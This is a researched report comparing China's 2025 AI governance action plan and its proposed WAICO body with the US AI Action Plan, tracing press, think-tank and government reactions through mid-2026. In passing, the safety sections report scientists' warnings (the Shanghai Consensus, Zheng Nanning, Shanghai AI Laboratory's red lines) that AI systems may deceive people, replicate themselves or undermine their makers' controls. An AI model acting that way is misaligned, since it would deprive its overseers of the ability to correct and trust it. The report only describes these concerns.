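# How the world read China's 2025 World AI Conference, and how it compared with America's AI Action Plan

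## The Shanghai conference and the two action plans of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Three days later, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The US plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to governments, companies and researchers everywhere. Whether Beijing chose its date as a reply to Washington is disputed.

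Both governments had taken positions on AI before July 2025. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, called for equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back, and supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on capacity-building (training, infrastructure and technical help that let a country use and develop AI itself). The United States supported it, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The American administration then changed, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches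 innovation above all* (2025).

### The conference and Li Qiang's proposal

WAIC, held every year in Shanghai, is China's flagship AI event, part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. The 2025 edition ran from 26 to 28 July. More than 800 companies exhibited, most of them Chinese, though Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon also took part, according to Brenda Goh's Reuters report *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*. The opening ceremony drew over 1,000 representatives from more than 40 countries and international organisations, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

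Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the conference for the second year running. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, noted in its *Special Edition* (2025) on the event that no official of that rank had come before 2024. The authorities did not publish Li's full remarks, so outsiders know the speech only from an official summary and from people in the hall.

In that summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025), Li called AI a global public good and made three suggestions. Countries should spread existing AI more widely, and China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South (developing and emerging countries). They should do more joint research and open-source work, with more exchange between companies. And they should agree as soon as possible on a common framework of rules. Li also said that humans must keep control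 of the technology however it evolves. China Daily reported that the risks he named were "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI.

Reporters picked out a sharper passage in which Li warned, without naming the United States, that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies. He also listed a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent among the bottlenecks. Goh pointed out that US rules already restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China.

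The conference drew prominent foreign guests. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, gave a keynote on his first visit to China. He argued that digital systems have an advantage over people because many copies of one model can run on different machines and pool what they learn, while people pass on knowledge slowly, sentence by sentence. He then discussed how humans can survive alongside systems that might overtake them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive. Schmidt said that China and the United States could build trust "step by step", and wanted them to discuss whether AI should be allowed to control weapons or replicate itself (Cao, 2025, *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*). Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI, also spoke, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent a video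 message.

Li announced WAICO in the morning. The details, such as they were, came in the afternoon from the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, at a meeting with representatives of over 30 countries, among them Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. Ma gave the organisation three aims:

- Cooperation on innovation. WAICO would be a platform that matches supply with demand and lowers barriers to the movement of "production factors" across borders.
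- Inclusive development. China would use WAICO to carry out the 2024 UN resolution and to help countries of the Global South build their own AI capacity.
- Joint governance. Members would bring their development strategies, rules and technical standards closer together and "gradually" form a global framework, with respect for differences in national policy.

Ma said that China was considering Shanghai for WAICO's headquarters because the city has a head start in AI. WAICO would support the UN as the main channel for governing AI and complement its work. Ma invited all interested countries to join the preparations, but gave no budget, voting rules or timetable. Concordia AI thought that WAICO could become a significant part of Chinese AI diplomacy, but that too little detail was public to judge. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, the Shanghai Municipal Government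 announced in *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### The Chinese plan

The official English text of China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has a short preamble and 13 one-paragraph points. Most sentences begin "We need to" or "We encourage". The preamble describes AI as "an international public good" and lists respect for national sovereignty among the guiding principles. AI sovereignty usually means a state's control over the AI it depends on, but Chinese officials also use the term for a state's right to govern AI by its own rules.

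Five of the points (1 to 4 and 9) are about building and using AI. They cover clean power, networks, data centres and computing power, and the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farming. Governments are to go first by using reliable AI in public services, and to check those systems regularly for safety. Point 2 includes a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", the closest the text comes to mentioning the American chip restrictions. Under point 4, countries of the Global South are to get help developing AI suited to their own conditions.

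Points 5 and 6 cover resources that countries could share. Under point 5, countries would build cross-border open-source communities and secure platforms, share technical documentation, and let "non-sensitive" technology flow openly. Open source here means software that anyone may inspect, reuse and change. The plan contains no specific commitment to release open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Point 5 pairs openness with a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Point 6 calls for data to move across borders in a "lawful, orderly and free" way. It suggests that countries explore a global mechanism or platform for data sharing, and proposes that they create high-quality datasets together while protecting privacy.

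Point 7 is devoted to energy, with joint standards for the energy and water efficiency of AI and support for low-power chips. Point 8 assigns technical standards to existing bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

Safety is mainly the business of point 10. Its measures are these:

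- Timely risk assessment, with prevention and response measures fitted to the risks found.
- A system for testing and evaluating AI risks, and management in tiers, so that different categories of system get different treatment.
- Sharing of information about safety risks and threats, and preparation for emergencies.
- Traceability of AI services, meaning records that would let an investigator follow misuse back to its source.
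- More research spending, and work to make AI more interpretable (so that people can understand why a system behaves as it does), more transparent and safer.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan includes another safety measure in point 12, which lists platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments among the forms of help for developing countries. If two countries recognise each other's assessments, a developer that passes in one does not have to repeat the whole assessment in the other. The plan does not specify which tests would count, who would run them, or when a model becomes too dangerous to release. It does not mention particular dangers such as biological weapons. It also omits military AI, on which the 2023 initiative had urged prudence.

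Point 11 of China's plan makes the UN "the main channel" for governing AI. It supports two UN mechanisms, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and ties the plan to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The same point contains the phrase "multilateral global digital governance system", which implies governance by governments alone. But point 13 is labelled multistakeholder governance, which gives companies, experts and civil society a share, and it encourages companies, think tanks and researchers to talk across borders. The plan does not settle how much say anyone outside government would have. Point 12, on capacity-building, calls on the leading AI countries to offer infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, datasets and events that bring buyers and sellers together.

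The plan has no deadlines, no budget and no mention of WAICO. Concordia AI observed that no Chinese government body had public responsibility for carrying it out, and that it came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, which made its authority debatable.

### The US plan

The White House's 28-page *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the names of Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks (the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (as national security adviser). They open by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which they compare to the space race. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Hujber (2025) puts the number of recommended federal actions at more than 90, and the plan names a lead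 agency for most of them.

The actions fall under three pillars. The first, on innovation, begins with deregulation. Agencies are to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award discretionary AI funding. The government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The second pillar, on infrastructure, calls for faster permits for data centres and chip factories, federal land for them, a larger electricity grid, domestic chip production and the training of electricians and technicians. The third covers exports, export controls, diplomacy and national security risks.

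President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on "woke AI" in the federal government, permits for data centres and AI exports (law firm Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Unlike the plan, which only makes recommendations, the orders direct agencies to act.

The export order shows most clearly what Washington wanted to offer other countries. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would then propose "full-stack" export packages that combine chips, servers and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each proposal must name its target countries and explain who will build, own and run the data centres. The Commerce Department selects packages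 in consultation with other departments, and those selected get priority access to federal support, which can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk and feasibility studies. All packages must comply with US export controls.

America's AI Action Plan offers this technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warns that countries left without it will turn to rivals. It also directs officials to extend export controls to the components of chipmaking machines and to explore location checks to make sure that advanced chips have not ended up in "countries of concern". Allies that sell what the United States withholds could face secondary tariffs.

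The White House favours open models but leaves the choice to developers. It argues that start-ups can adapt such models without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and academics need access to the weights for rigorous experiments. It also makes a strategic argument that open models could become global standards, so the leading ones ought to be American and "founded on American values". It proposes modest actions to give start-ups and academics easier access to computing power and to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

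The plan gives much of the testing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models, the most capable systems, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and helping people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also check adversaries' AI for backdoors and foreign influence, and study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, the plan includes a research programme on interpretability and control under the Pentagon's research agency. The language on biosecurity is unusually firm for a document so hostile to regulation. Federally funded institutions would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and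 customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises.

A short passage in the American plan, headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the ITU among the bodies where AI frameworks have come up. The White House objects that too many of these efforts favour burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The State and Commerce departments are to use the American position in these bodies to argue for rules that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence"; the plan does not propose leaving them. The Chinese plan gives two of the listed bodies, the UN and the ITU, a central role.

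### The two plans compared

| | US plan, 23 July 2025 | Chinese plan, 26 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | American dominance in AI | Wider access to AI and a common framework for governing it |
| Audience | US federal agencies; abroad, allies and partners | All countries, companies and researchers, with special attention to the Global South |
| Exports | Full-stack packages with federal support; stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | No export programme; joint infrastructure, training and industry matchmaking; fewer technology barriers |
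| Open models | Support for leading American open-weight models; developers decide on release | Cross-border open-source communities, with compliance and safety rules; no specific commitment on model weights |
| Safety | CAISI evaluations of frontier and foreign models; research on interpretability and control; biosecurity screening | Risk assessment, testing, threat-information sharing, traceability, mutual recognition of safety assessments |
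| Named implementing bodies | Commerce (including CAISI), State, Defense, Energy and other agencies | No Chinese government body; the UN and international standards organisations as forums |

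## First readings in July and August 2025: contrast, convergence and safety

### The press and the dispute over timing

Within a day or two, reporters were presenting the Shanghai conference as a contrast between Washington, which wanted to win the AI race, and Beijing, which was offering everyone else an alternative. Goh wrote for Reuters that China was "positioning itself as an alternative to the US". Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025), for Deutsche Welle, contrasted Li Qiang's call for common rules with President Trump's plan to cut regulation, and eNCA's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* drew the same contrast for South African readers. OODA Loop's *China lays out its AI vision* reproduces the opening paragraph of a Financial Times article that contrasted the Chinese vision with "America First" and quoted George Chen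 of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought that China wanted to look like a "defender of multilateralism". An analyst in Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) already saw two camps forming.

The evidence for this frame was thin and consisted mostly of Li's remark about an "exclusive game", the three days between the two plans, and a few quotations from analysts. The outlets were also not fully independent of one another, since Sobhan's report credits Reuters and the French agency AFP. The Financial Times reported that Li had announced two new UN mechanisms, but the Chinese plan only supports two that were already on the UN's agenda.

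Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, attended the conference in Shanghai. In *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, Thorbecke called Li's message "a far cry" from Washington's goals and judged the Chinese approach more strategic in the long run, because China had cheap products to back it up. Alibaba improved its own model's coding skills about a week after the start-up Moonshot released an open model that was good at coding. State-backed media counted 1,500 large Chinese models and more than 5,000 AI companies, though Thorbecke did not expect all of the companies to survive the next five or ten years. Thorbecke also warned against taking either government at its word, because it was unclear how many countries would side with China, and because Trump, who had promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead, had just let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to Chinese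 buyers.

Specialists disagreed about whether Beijing timed its plan as a reply. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Graham Brookie, who runs the Washington think tank's technology programmes, wrote that the closeness of the dates was "no coincidence", but gave no further evidence. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy who attended the conference, thought it probably was a coincidence. His interviewer, Hendrix (2025), noted in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that the organisers had planned the event long in advance. But Webster suspected that Chinese diplomats, who have several names for such proposals, may have picked "action plan" because they knew an American one was coming.

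Beijing had plenty of notice of the US plan. Trump ordered it in January 2025, and the administration then received more than 10,000 public comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Concordia AI also found Li's main points very similar to those of his speech at the 2024 conference, six months before Trump took office. So Beijing may well have borrowed the title, but it did not need the American plan to decide what to say. The proposal for WAICO, however, was new in 2025, so the similarity between the speeches cannot explain when Beijing chose to announce it.

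### The contrast reading

Most specialists who compared the two plans that summer saw them as opposites. Webster told Hendrix that the American plan has an adversarial frame on its cover ("Winning the Race"), while the Chinese one proposes to work things out together at the UN. The two countries' policies also differed. The United States was moving to deregulate and build, while China already has binding rules for generative AI, which require platforms to make sure that AI-generated content carries a visible label. China also bans companies from using customers' personal data to charge some of them more. Webster stressed that China uses the same body of rules to enforce political censorship.

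Webster concluded from this that if American companies are ahead and their government does little to restrain them, an international framework promoted by China gives nobody much leverage over them. The framework might restrain Chinese developers, and other states could limit what American companies do within those states' borders, but neither would contain a danger that began in an American laboratory. Webster was agnostic about whether such dangers are near.

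Charles Mok, another Stanford researcher, put the contrast more strongly. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, wrote that the plans "could not be more different" and called the Chinese one a charm offensive. The word "governance" hardly occurs in the American plan, Mok noted, and where it does, the subject is mainly Chinese influence in international bodies. (Mok was wrong on one detail, that China published its plan only in Chinese. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted an English text dated the same day.)

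These writers agreed that the plans differed but not on how. The commentary contrasts a cooperative China with a domineering America, but also an authoritarian China with an open America. Both contrasts appear in the Atlantic Council's collection. Konstantinos Komaitis, a governance specialist at the Council, set Chinese state control against American "openness, markets, and liberal norms". Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist there, found that the US plan treats partners largely as customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

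Readers disagreed most clearly over who would govern AI under the Chinese plan. Webster was struck that it endorses a multistakeholder model, because China has traditionally wanted governments alone to run the internet. Mok expected states to set standards through the UN, with little or no say for anyone else. The text has passages that support each reading. Decades of Chinese diplomacy also support Mok's, and Webster gave a reason for Beijing's attachment to the UN, where China holds a veto in the Security Council.

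Mok also reported details that complicate the picture of American withdrawal. The ITU, a UN agency on which the Chinese plan relies for standards, had published more than 150 standards related to AI. Its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and Marco Rubio had endorsed her for a second term a year earlier than the schedule required. The administration, though often hostile to UN bodies, evidently wanted to keep its influence in this one.

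A more basic problem with the contrast reading is that the American plan was written for American agencies and the Chinese one for foreigners. Mok wrote that China's own strategy for winning is in other planning documents, and that this one exists to make a good impression abroad. Much, but not all, of the difference in tone therefore reflects the difference in audience. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* found that both plans call for a rapid build-out of infrastructure but differ on its environmental impact. China proposed joint standards for energy and water efficiency, while the White House proposed to cut back environmental review so that data centres could be built faster.

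### The convergence reading

Just Security also published the best-developed case for the other side. *The AI Action Plans* starts from the same difference in rhetoric but argues that the underlying strategies were growing alike. According to the article, both governments want faster adoption of AI at home, promote exports and open models with state support, and manage risks without letting safety slow development. Scott Singer, who co-wrote the article, studies Chinese AI policy as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

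According to Just Security, the American and Chinese governments both changed course on AI adoption. The Biden administration had concentrated on the most advanced models, partly because it thought AI might soon improve itself rapidly. The Chinese government had spent several years cracking down on its technology companies and imposing ideological control on them, and loosened some of these restrictions when it needed growth. By 2025 both governments had concluded that AI could contribute to the whole economy and that they should speed this up.

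The American plan supports this. Its full text, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), identifies slow adoption in large organisations, rather than a lack of good models, as the main bottleneck. It calls for a "try-first" culture across industry. Companies would test AI tools in regulatory sandboxes (settings in which a regulator relaxes its usual rules) under agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. The standards institute would run efforts for health care, energy and farming, and measure how much AI raises productivity in real tasks. In the Brookings collection, Ivan Lopez objected that medicine needs rigorous evaluation first, and cited a review in which only 5% of studies of large language models used data from real patient care.

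The Chinese plan released in Shanghai is weaker evidence for the claim. It borrows the slogan "AI Plus" from Chinese domestic policy but gives no Chinese ministry a task. The convergence reading was still right about adoption, and the best evidence for it is the domestic "AI+" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued at the end of August. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* explains that such a document travels down to ever lower levels of government, where ambitious officials study it for clues to what Beijing will reward. The American government could not count on the same obedience from its bureaucracy, though its plan was far more precise about which procedures to use.

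The second claim, about exports and open models, fits the American plan closely. Just Security describes the export packages as a real departure, since the Biden administration had largely left companies to promote their own products. The White House also dropped the Biden administration's caution about open models, praising their benefits without discussing their risks. Chinese developers had their own strong reasons to favour openness. Their models were cheaper and needed less computing power, and after the success of DeepSeek's model in January 2025, Beijing regarded them as internationally competitive.

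Here too, the Chinese text does not fully support the argument. It has no export programme, and it qualifies its support for open source with compliance and safety rules that the American section on open models lacks. The case for a Chinese export drive rests on what Chinese companies do. Thibaut wrote in the Atlantic Council's collection that Huawei, for example, has long sold governments an "AI in a Box", often with financial incentives and follow-up training that promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology. Thibaut saw the American packages as a late copy of this offer, without the diplomacy that makes it work.

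Both governments attach values to the AI they sell. The US plan orders the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk framework, while Chinese regulators vet models for agreement with "core socialist values". Webster, who has spent years translating Chinese regulations, found the American demand for "objective" AI uncomfortably similar to them. He also noted that neither plan settles when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly.

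Experts disagreed about what the similarities implied. Mark Scott, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's collection, hoped that common interests in better datasets, wider access and energy grids might lead to modest cooperation, such as sharing public health data. Just Security argued instead that two governments with the same goals compete for the same customers, and that the one that carries out its plan better will win. This argument is more convincing than Scott's for exports, where one country's sale is often the other's loss, but less so for health data, which both can use at once.

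The terms of the American offer mattered more to buying countries than its resemblance to China's. Cameron Kerry of Brookings was chairing a discussion of "sovereign AI" when the US plan came out. Its examples were the Eurostack and the India Stack, European and Indian projects to build more of the technology at home. Kerry saw value in American exports themselves, which he thought would create jobs and counter Chinese influence. He also thought that partners should think hard before relying on products subject to the Chinese Communist Party's leadership.

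He objected to the bundling. Serious advocates of sovereignty know that they need some American technology, so they look for a balance, building what is strategically important or what they are good at and buying the rest. An "all-or-nothing sales pitch" makes that balance harder to find and strengthens their fears of dependence. The export order supports his premise, since it reserves federal backing for complete packages. A government that wanted American chips and its own models could still buy the chips, but without the loans and guarantees meant to make the American offer attractive.

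Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) made much the same complaint in its title. It also suggested that the plan's support for open-source AI might create an opening for middle powers such as Britain. That qualifies Kerry's argument, because a country can download an open model and run it on its own machines without accepting the rest of the bundle.

### Safety in the plans and at the conference

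The third claim is that both governments regard safety as legitimate but secondary. In Just Security's account, they reached this position from opposite directions. Biden had ranked safety roughly level with economic opportunity, and Trump demoted it, while Chinese policy documents had slowly begun to cover frontier risks in more depth. The Americans had started so far ahead that their plan was still the more detailed of the two.

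The texts support that ranking. The US plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", yet it specifies the risks to test for and which agencies should do the testing. It would also set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, prepare emergency teams for failures of AI systems, and invite academics to a "hackathon" to probe models for weaknesses. The corresponding language in the Chinese plan is to "explore categorized and tiered management approaches". The ranking is reversed on cooperation between states, where China proposed that countries share information about threats and recognise one another's safety assessments. The American measures are mostly domestic, except that officials are to persuade allies to adopt the same biosecurity screening. This may be why Concordia AI called the Chinese safety proposals "detailed" while Just Security called some of them vague.

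Just Security suggests that both governments expect to deal with the risks once they have secured a competitive advantage. Neither plan contains such a statement, but two remarks hint at it. The White House calls the risks in American models a likely "preview" of what its adversaries will have later. In Shanghai, Webster heard several people argue similarly that the Americans will run into the dangers first because they are further ahead, which gives anyone who believes it a reason to wait and watch.

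There was more talk of safety at the conference than the Chinese plan would suggest. The fullest record comes from Concordia AI, which hosted a forum there on AI safety and governance and helped write one of the risk frameworks launched at the conference. It therefore had an interest in the subject's success, but its account is specific and often unflattering.

For the first time, one of the conference's flagship sessions was explicitly about safety. It was organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. An official from the state planning agency publicly confirmed for the first time that the association had government support. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated think tank with a large role in testing and standards, warned that advanced AI could help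 people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. In the main forum, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning argued that an AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans could not predict or control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April, but had not spoken publicly on the subject before.

The safety session also produced a revised set of voluntary company commitments. Five firms, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, joined the original 17 signatories, bringing the total to 22. The new version adds a promise to take part in international dialogue and a broader promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields". It does not define those risks, and it drops the earlier mention of AI agents and of AI in robots. Concordia AI judged the companies' descriptions of how they carry out the commitments too generic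 to reveal much about any one company.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, wrote a more detailed framework with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception by models and self-replication. An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against these red lines and warning signs.

Safety featured more prominently in the flagship sessions in 2025 than in 2024, but its share of the wider programme hardly changed. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance out of more than 100, compared with 15 in 2024. The official account of the ministerial meeting emphasised closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries more than it did risk.

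Scientists issued the strongest statement of the week, the "Shanghai Consensus", at a meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July, just before the conference. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Concordia AI's chief executive. They warned that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, and called for developers to give assurances that their systems are safe, for countries to commit to red lines that others can verify, and for more research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had described the danger as largely in the future, while the signatories now held that some existing systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine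 their makers' controls.

None of this bound the Chinese government. Webster told Hendrix that the rules then in force did not seriously address the risk of a superintelligent system. Hinton met the Shanghai party secretary and a vice minister of science, but the official accounts of those meetings do not reveal which dangers they discussed.

### Who issued the Chinese plan

The importance of the Chinese plan depends partly on whose plan it is, and observers attributed it differently. Concordia AI and Just Security took care to attribute it to the conference rather than the government. Goh reported that the foreign ministry had released it online, and Webster called it a Chinese government document. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), published in a state newspaper, attributed it to "China and global partners", although Webster had pointed out that no other government or organisation signed on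 to it.

The confusion over who issued the plan begins with the official text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the plan on its website, under a sentence that names the conference and its high-level meeting as the publisher. A ministry spokesman then described it as an expression of "China's wisdom and contribution", as quoted in *Toward a Shared Future*, from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Beijing therefore endorsed the plan but did not formally issue it.

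A plan from the State Council would have told Chinese officials what to do, as the "AI+" plan did a month later, and outsiders could have asked which ministry was responsible for safety testing or for sharing information about threats. Because the Chinese plan was a conference document, they had nobody to ask. Beijing could therefore take credit for the proposals abroad without committing itself to carry them out at home. This also limits what that summer's comparisons can show, since the American recommendations at least go to named agencies that answer to the president. Just Security treated the Chinese plan as a sign of where policy was heading and not as a programme for Chinese agencies. That reading gave the text about as much authority as the evidence allowed.

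## The debate over China's bid to lead, up to June 2026

The Chinese plan was not binding within China. It was aimed at other countries, and over the next year commentators argued about whether those countries would follow Beijing. The commentators paid most attention to the Global South because developing countries hold a majority of votes in the UN General Assembly.

### Technology joined to diplomacy

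In the Atlantic Council's collection from the summer of 2025, Kenton Thibaut argued that China's advantage came from combining technology with diplomacy. While companies like Huawei sell technology abroad, Chinese diplomats spend years building coalitions of developing countries that vote with Beijing in UN bodies. Thibaut welcomed the American aim of countering Chinese influence in those bodies but could not see who would carry it out. The State Department faced deep staffing cuts, and many of the people at risk had experience and relationships in these forums. Thibaut gave no example of a vote that such a coalition had swung.

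Iria Puyosa, another contributor, explained why the Chinese offer might appeal to the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The G77 and China have long argued that global rules should suit countries at different stages of development. The Chinese plan presents AI as a means of development, while the American goal of market dominance could make buyers wary of relying on a supplier that seems indifferent to their needs. Governments in Africa and in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and South Africa, want control over their own data, so the Chinese emphasis on sovereignty may also suit them.

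Digital-rights organisations in Africa and Latin America often criticise their governments for adopting data rules influenced by China. Puyosa pointed out that "secure" data flows in Chinese policy often means that the state keeps control of the data, and these organisations fear surveillance and repression. Support from the G77 would therefore come from governments whose leaders are attracted by provisions that some of their citizens oppose.

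Konstantinos Komaitis saw a push for state control behind the word "sovereignty". He argued that Beijing works through the UN to shift the international order towards its own model and presents itself as the voice of the Global South. He thought some fragmentation was inevitable, but did not expect a clean split into two camps.

Trisha Ray compared WAICO with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. In the 2000s Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa opposed ICANN's role, fearing American control. Ray argued that Washington had gained a great deal from setting the agenda in such bodies, including by keeping some subjects off it, and that the White House now undervalued this power. She suggested that China might soon launch an "ICANN for AI", and that other countries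 might react to it quite differently than they had to ICANN.

Comparing WAICO to ICANN is more useful for understanding influence over an agenda than power over technology. Anyone who wants a working domain name depends on the shared directory that ICANN coordinates. AI has no such directory, so WAICO would have little to withhold from a country that ignored it.

### How governments responded

The UN was already setting up its own forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. On 24 September, the day before the dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the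 Promise and Perils of AI*.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* that no other country pushed back in this way, and describes the speech as a sharper break than the American refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration that February. Trump's first administration had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Kratsios also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation" and offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. The United States stayed away from the launch of the dialogue, though Microsoft and Meta took part. Kratsios repeated the rejection in February 2026 and argued that AI governance "must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

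China used the same UN meetings to side with developing countries. It warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls.

Analysts doubted that an American absence would be enough to give China the lead. CSIS thought that it left a gap China seemed ready to fill, but also that global governance means little without the country that leads in the technology. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected China to gain influence within international organisations, but thought the organisations themselves might lose influence. Graham Webster had raised a similar doubt in July. Absence would also put the United States at risk. Axios (2025) pointed out that if AI caused a disaster, the country might not be part of any global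 agreement on dealing with it.

Xi Jinping promoted WAICO in person on 1 November 2025, at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. These were his first comments on the proposal, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC in counter* (2025). Xi said that WAICO could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Trump had flown home after a meeting with Xi that produced a one-year deal to roll back some trade and technology controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stood in for him, the Texas broadcaster KVIA reported. Unlike the previous year's declaration, the final declaration did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization. Analysts cited by Taiwan News saw Washington's influence in the omission.

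Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have put an official position on WAICO on record before July 2026, but both made clear which forums they preferred. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy for EU* (2026), a resolution of 20 May, called on the European Commission to coordinate positions in the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN. It also called for a coalition of like-minded partners to move faster on high standards. In a British parliamentary debate on 23 June, recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister listed the AI summits, the G7, the UN and partnerships with national AI security institutes. One member said that any international agreement depends on China's willingness to enter into it, and asked the minister to define British AI sovereignty. The minister answered the question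 about sovereignty but did not mention China.

CSIS found that Western states generally supported the UN dialogue, so this silence is not evidence of hostility to global talks. It also found that many of those states wanted independent experts to lead the dialogue, while governments in the Global South put more weight on the prerogatives of states.

### *Nature*'s case for joining and the censorship objection

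*China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025), an editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, argued that a global coordinating body was in every country's interest and that governments "should get on board" with WAICO. Its reasons were that AI models can fail unpredictably, aid criminals and worsen inequality, and that some prominent researchers fear they could one day destroy humanity. Meanwhile, the United States, home to many of the most powerful models, had no national AI regulations and expected fiercely competing companies to police themselves.

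A week earlier, Nature's news article *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation* quoted the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, who said that on transparency and AI policy "China is the good guy at the moment". The article noted that Chinese firms tend to release open-weight models and are less intent than Western ones on building machines that could outsmart people. It also acknowledged that a binding agreement faces many hurdles.

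Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* said that Chinese safety requirements, such as pre-release checks and watermarks on AI-generated content, were reshaping global standards as foreign firms adopted Chinese models. That inference is doubtful, because downloading a Chinese model does not make a foreign company subject to China's labelling rules. Digital Watch also suggested that a framework like the one for nuclear oversight could help governments verify compliance.

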